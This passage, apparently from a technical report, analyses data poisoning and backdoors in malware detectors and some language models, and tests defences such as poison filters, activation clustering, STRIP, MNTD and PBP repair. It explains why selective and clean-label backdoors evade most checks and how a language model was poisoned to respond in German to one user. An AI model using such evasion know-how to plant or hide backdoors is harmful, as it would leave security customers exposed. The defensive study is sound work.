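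The filter first uses clustering to pick out records that lie apart from the rest. It then adds each suspect record to the training data of a small test model and rejects the record if the model's accuracy falls by more than a set limit. Combining the two steps is a compromise, because clustering alone raises many false alarms and testing every record separately takes a long time.

Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues tested the framework on a public collection of network traffic. They poisoned some records by adding slight random noise and giving them wrong labels, and the filter removed up to 90% of the poisoned records. In a test that combined poison with a change in the data, the full system was 90% accurate after the change. Accuracy was 75% without the poison filter, and 65% without the drift alarm and the retraining it triggers.

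This kind of poison was easy to find because random wrong labels reduce overall accuracy. But in the Bi-Iocane experiments, thousands of mislabelled files together barely changed the average F1 score, so the effect of any one of them would be too small to measure. A filter of this kind can also reject rare but valuable records, such as the first examples of a new attack. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet distinguish benign from malicious drift and may treat a legitimate change in a network service as a threat.

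A company could make the filter more sensitive by testing files in groups instead of one at a time. It would train one candidate model with all the files from a suspect source and another without them, then compare the models' recall for each family on the reference set. If one family's recall drops only when the suspect files are included, and by more than it varies between clean retrainings, those files are probably the cause.

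## Checks for hidden triggers and the repair of a poisoned model

Training a detector with and without a suspect source exposes poison that lowers recall on the reference set. A backdoor lowers recall only on files that carry the trigger, and a company that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have any such files. So it needs other ways to look for backdoors, and a plan for repairing the detector if it finds one.

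### Why a backdoor stays silent

Suppose a reference set holds 24,000 malicious files, none with the trigger, and the clean detector catches 22,800 of them. An ideal backdoored detector catches the same 22,800, so there are no negative flips. Adding another 100,000 files without the trigger would not change that. The backdoors that Yang and colleagues tested in *Jigsaw Puzzle* came close to this ideal.

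Guessing the trigger is impractical too. The detector used 10,000 yes-or-no features, and the trigger for the Mobisec family was a set of 20, which could be chosen in about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways. Part of the trigger might be enough to set off the backdoor, but the company would still have to try it on malware from the right family. The trigger doesn't make an app look strange, because the average malicious app in the collection has about 50 of the features and some have more than 200.

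When the attacker releases malware with the trigger, the detector passes it without an alert. Live monitoring shows nothing until a sandbox, an investigation or a second model identifies a missed file. The company can then compare that file with members of the same malware family that the detector still catches, and look for features that only the missed file has.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors assumes

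Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that nobody with realistic computing power can detect certain backdoors. The attacker in their proofs is a contractor who trains a model and delivers it to a customer.

Their first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes its verdict if the signature is valid. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, so the customer can't find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction doesn't hide the signature check itself, so a customer who examines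 the model's parameters might notice it.

The second construction withstands inspection by a customer who sees every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and whose output layer is the only part adjusted in training. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Recognising the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption methods on. A version for another simple network relies on a different problem being hard.

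Some backdoors in threat detectors may still be detectable despite these results. Someone who submits files to a shared feed controls neither the random numbers nor the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fail their strictest standard of undetectability, because it tends to leave statistical traces. The second construction also doesn't cover decision trees or networks in which every layer is trained. It matters most to a company that buys a finished model from a supplier it can't check.

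Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a secret trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The training procedure must have learned the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models, with a trigger rule that depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. Using 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker installed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

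The proof is of limited help against the backdoors in malware experiments. A company rarely has thousands of triggered files with known labels, and Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is the hard part. Also, the proof covers attacks that give poisoned examples the attacker's chosen label, but most of the malware backdoors described earlier are clean-label attacks.

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. Suppose it works modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and someone needs 40 + 25. They pick a random number, such as 70, and ask the program for 40 + 70 and 25 − 70. The correct answers are 10 and 55, which they then ask the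 program to add, giving 65. The chance that all three answers are right is about 61%. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 65, even if the program is wrong about 40 + 25 itself.

The method works because it can rebuild one sum from other, random sums. The proofs apply when the true labels nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the difference between malicious and benign software has such a form, so the method isn't yet a defence for malware detectors.

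### Filtering files before training

The earliest place to check for poisoned files is the incoming feed. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter from three models trained on separate, trusted data. One uses how often each byte value occurs, another the text and library names in the file, and the third the file's structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree on its label.

The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily modified malware and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model did nearly all the work:

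| Model | Heavily modified files removed |
|---|---|
| Byte values | 25.0% |
| Text and library names | 18.4% |
| Structure | 94.2% |
| Any of the three | 95.6% |

The three models together removed only 1.4 percentage points more than the structural model alone. The filter might do much worse against files whose alterations leave their structure intact.

The most lightly modified files did the most damage to the detector's recall, but Dolejš and colleagues don't report what share of them the filter removed. They say the structural model easily recognises this kind of modification, which suggests that the filter would help. They also don't report the recall of a detector retrained on the filtered feed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage the filter prevents.

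A removal rate of 95.6% may not stop a targeted attack. If an attacker submitted 1,000 poisoned files, about 44 would get through. In the Bi-Iocane experiments, 25 near-copies per target were usually enough for the attack to succeed, though those files differed from the ones in this test.

The filter also rejects 15.5% of clean files, or 15,500 out of 100,000 a day. Analysts can't check that many, so the company would have to discard most of them. The models probably disagree most about unfamiliar software, so the discarded files may include the new malware that the update was meant to cover. The filter would probably accept the poisoned files for a clean-label backdoor, since those files are benign and all three models may classify them as benign.

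### Looking for clusters in the training data

Other checks examine the training set after the model has learned from it. Utomo and colleagues list signs that earlier defences look for, including unusual values, clusters, and a direction in feature space that the poisoned files share. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a method called *spectral signatures*, which finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the examples vary most. Poisoned images tend to lie far out along this direction, and removing them weakens the backdoor considerably.

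Activation clustering looks for two groups within one class. For each file, it records the activations, or output values, of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer. If some benign files carry a trigger, the network should process them differently from the rest. The method reduces the activations to ten numbers per file, splits the class into two clusters and raises an alarm if the smaller cluster holds less than 35% of the files.

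Yang and colleagues tried this on detectors with their selective backdoors. The table gives the size of the smaller cluster among benign apps:

| Protected family | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43% | 30% |
| Leadbolt | 31% | 26% |
| Tencentprotect | 32% | 44% |

The 35% rule would flag two of the three poisoned detectors, but also two of the three clean ones. Although the attack poisoned no malware, the rule would flag the malware class every time, because the smaller cluster there always held 4% of the apps. A second measure, of how clearly the clusters separate, didn't distinguish clean from poisoned detectors either.

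The poisoned apps made up only about 0.1% of the benign class. A cluster with 26% or more of the apps must therefore consist almost entirely of unpoisoned apps, so the method was separating different kinds of benign software. Photographs of one kind of object may be similar enough for a trigger to stand out, but games, banking apps and text editors differ greatly even without a trigger.

### Testing single files and whole models

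STRIP tests one file at a time. It combines the file's features with those of each of 100 clean samples and measures the detector's uncertainty about each mixture as entropy. A verdict with probabilities of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one with 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. An ordinary file should give varied, uncertain verdicts, whereas a strong trigger should keep producing the same confident one, so low entropy suggests a trigger.

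MNTD tests the whole model for backdoors. The defender trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with random backdoors, and runs the same set of inputs through each. The defender then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. To test a suspect model, the defender runs the inputs through it, and the meta-classifier uses the outputs to classify the model as clean or backdoored. An optional step, query tuning, adjusts the inputs so that the outputs of clean and backdoored models are easier to tell apart.

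Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models using 2% of the training data. They then tested MNTD on 256 clean and 256 backdoored detectors, and STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered samples. The AUC values, for which 0.5 is chance, were:

| Malware that the backdoor protects | STRIP | MNTD with query tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Any malware | 0.801 | 0.960 |
| Mobisec | 0.486 | 0.518 |
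| Leadbolt | 0.396 | 0.545 |
| Tencentprotect | 0.472 | 0.533 |

Both methods had some success against the general backdoor and almost none against the selective ones. Without query tuning, MNTD's AUC was 0.836 for the general backdoor and at most 0.557 for the selective ones.

STRIP is less useful than its AUC of 0.801 suggests. When set to wrongly reject 3% of clean samples, it caught only 3% of samples with the general trigger, no better than picking samples at random. When set to wrongly reject 15%, it caught about two thirds of samples with the general trigger, but only 10% to 12% of those with a selective trigger. At that setting, a company that receives 100,000 files a day would get about 15,000 false alarms. STRIP was designed for images. Mixing the features of two apps can produce a sample unlike any real app, which makes the detector uncertain even when the trigger is present.

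MNTD also worked against a published general backdoor attack, reaching an AUC of 0.919 on decision trees that Yang and colleagues had poisoned at a rate of 4% with the stealthiest method of Severi and colleagues. But its shadow models contained only general backdoors, so the meta-classifier had no examples of selective ones to learn from. Its AUC on selective backdoors stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, even when MNTD was given the list of 2,171 features the attacker could add to real apps.

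A defender could try training shadow models with a selective backdoor for each known family. Yang and colleagues suggest scanning one family at a time but didn't test this. They point out that an attacker could divide a family into smaller groups and protect each separately.

The study also tested Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest set of features that makes a detector classify malware as benign. A backdoor should make that set unusually small, but the search found sets of 21 features in the clean detectors and 20 to 28 in the poisoned ones. Clean detectors also have weaknesses, so finding such a set doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

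A company that uses these checks can therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model has no selective backdoor.

### After an alarm

If the evidence points to poisoning, the company has to protect its customers while it finds the cause. A sensible order is:

1. **Stop automatic updates.** Further retraining could take in more poison. The company should keep the suspect model, its training data and the logs, because it will need them to trace the attack.
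2. **Return to a trusted version.** This should be a version from before the first suspect file arrived. The previous release may contain the same backdoor.
3. **Trace the suspect files.** Starting from the malware that the detector missed, the company looks for training files with similar features, then for others from the same accounts or with labels from the same source.
4. **Retrain without them.** If the company normally updates an existing model, it should start from the trusted version's parameters, and it should also remove the suspect files from any stored sample that it replays in later updates.
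5. **Retest.** The new model should pass the usual tests and catch the malware that exposed the problem. If the company has identified a likely trigger, it can copy those feature values into the feature lists of known malware and see whether the scores fall more than a clean detector's do.

Returning to an old version also loses what the detector has since learned about new malware. In the earlier example, a poisoned update that targeted one malware family lowered total recall by 0.375 percentage points. If customers encounter 100,000 malicious files a month, the poisoned update causes 375 extra misses a month. If the trusted version is three months old and its recall on all malware is two percentage points lower, returning to it causes about 2,000 extra misses a month.

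The old version may still be the better choice if the 375 files are ransomware and most of the 2,000 are nuisance adware. A general backdoor makes the comparison harder because the attacker can add the trigger to other malware, which could increase the number of misses at any time.

The harm done by going back to an earlier model also depends on how long the poison went unnoticed, because concept drift can make going back a year much worse than going back a month.

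The company can avoid much of the loss by running both versions and flagging a file if either one does. The new version covers recent malware, and the trusted one covers files that the new one learned to miss from the poisoned data. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate lies between 0.1% and 0.2%. Scanning takes longer, and malware that is both new and protected by the backdoor can still get past both. In the meantime, the company can use signatures to block exact copies of the missed files it has already confirmed.

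### Why adding clean data may not help

A company might try to dilute the poison with clean files instead of tracing it. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger.

One experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network mistook 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. In both cases the network almost always labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, so the clean data extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker hadn't poisoned.

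In a second experiment, Clarke and colleagues created the poison by instructing a language model to answer in German and having it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Another copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered Michael in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

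Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always contain both the trigger and the ordinary task, so the model can't tell which one explains the unusual behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. A simple formula expresses this:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c)).

L is the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matching data. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is:

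| Clean examples | Unrelated (q = 0) | Closely matching (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 alongside 100,000 clean ones in the German experiment. It also needs a trigger that is absent from the clean data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared.

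The experiments used two small language models and one digit classifier, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in malware detectors. A detector's training set already contains huge numbers of clean files without the trigger, so adding more might change little. The finding is more relevant to a company that tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone. The batch could look harmless in that test and still create a backdoor in a model trained on the full set. It is safer to train two models on the full set, one with the batch and one without, and compare them.

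If the company knows the trigger, retraining the model on correctly labelled malware that carries it should help more than retraining on ordinary clean files, because those samples directly contradict the planted rule.

### Repairing a network after training

A company that bought its detector may not have the training data and so can't retrain from scratch. It can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of trusted files, but this often leaves a backdoor in place. Training on files without the trigger does little to change a rule that applies only to files with it.

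*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, introduces a stronger repair method for neural networks. It uses the observation that a backdoor depends mostly on a small group of neurons. Adding the trigger to a piece of malware greatly changes the activations of these neurons.

PBP first looks for those neurons without knowing the trigger. It trains a new network on the trusted files while pushing the average and spread of each layer's activations towards the values stored in the suspect network. Those values were recorded during the suspect network's training, which included poisoned files. The parts of the new network that receive the strongest corrections show which neurons probably belong to the backdoor.

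The second step repairs the suspect network. PBP adds random noise to the network's parameters, then fine-tunes it on the trusted files. In alternate rounds, it reverses the direction of the updates to the marked neurons, which drives them away from their old behaviour. The rounds in between use ordinary training to limit the damage to the network's normal performance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on a general backdoor in EMBER and on a selective one in Android apps from AndroZoo, with trusted files equal to 10% of the training data:

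| Dataset and share of poison | Triggered malware missed before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy on ordinary files, before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9%, 96.5% |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
| AndroZoo, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
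| AndroZoo, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

PBP reduced the attack's success from 100% to almost 0%, the figures given in the paper's summary, in only some of the Android tests. On EMBER, the repaired networks still missed more than 15% of triggered malware. The selective backdoor, which STRIP and MNTD could hardly detect, was easier to remove than the general one. The Android test covered only one family, Kuguo, the largest in the collection.

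The repair lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to benign files that the repaired network classifies as malicious. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so if all the extra errors are false alarms, the false positive rate rises by nearly five points, far above the 0.1% limit in many detection tasks. The company could raise the threshold, but some of the triggered malware would then get through again, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much.

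The false alarms may also explain part of the success on EMBER. The trigger there was so effective that even a clean network missed almost 90% of the malware carrying it. The repaired network missed far less, perhaps because it had become more likely to label any file malicious.

Another 20 rounds of ordinary training recovered some of the accuracy on the Android apps. With 0.5% poison, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, but the network also missed more of the triggered malware (5.7%, up from 3.8%). At the higher poison rates, the extra training improved both figures, but accuracy stayed about one percentage point below that of a clean network.

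PBP also worked against the Android backdoor with trusted files equal to 1% of the training data, or 983 apps. A company could collect that many, but it has to be sure they are clean. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned files among them to future work. PBP requires a neural network, so it can't repair decision trees like EMBER's, but a company that still has its training data can remove the suspect files and train new trees.
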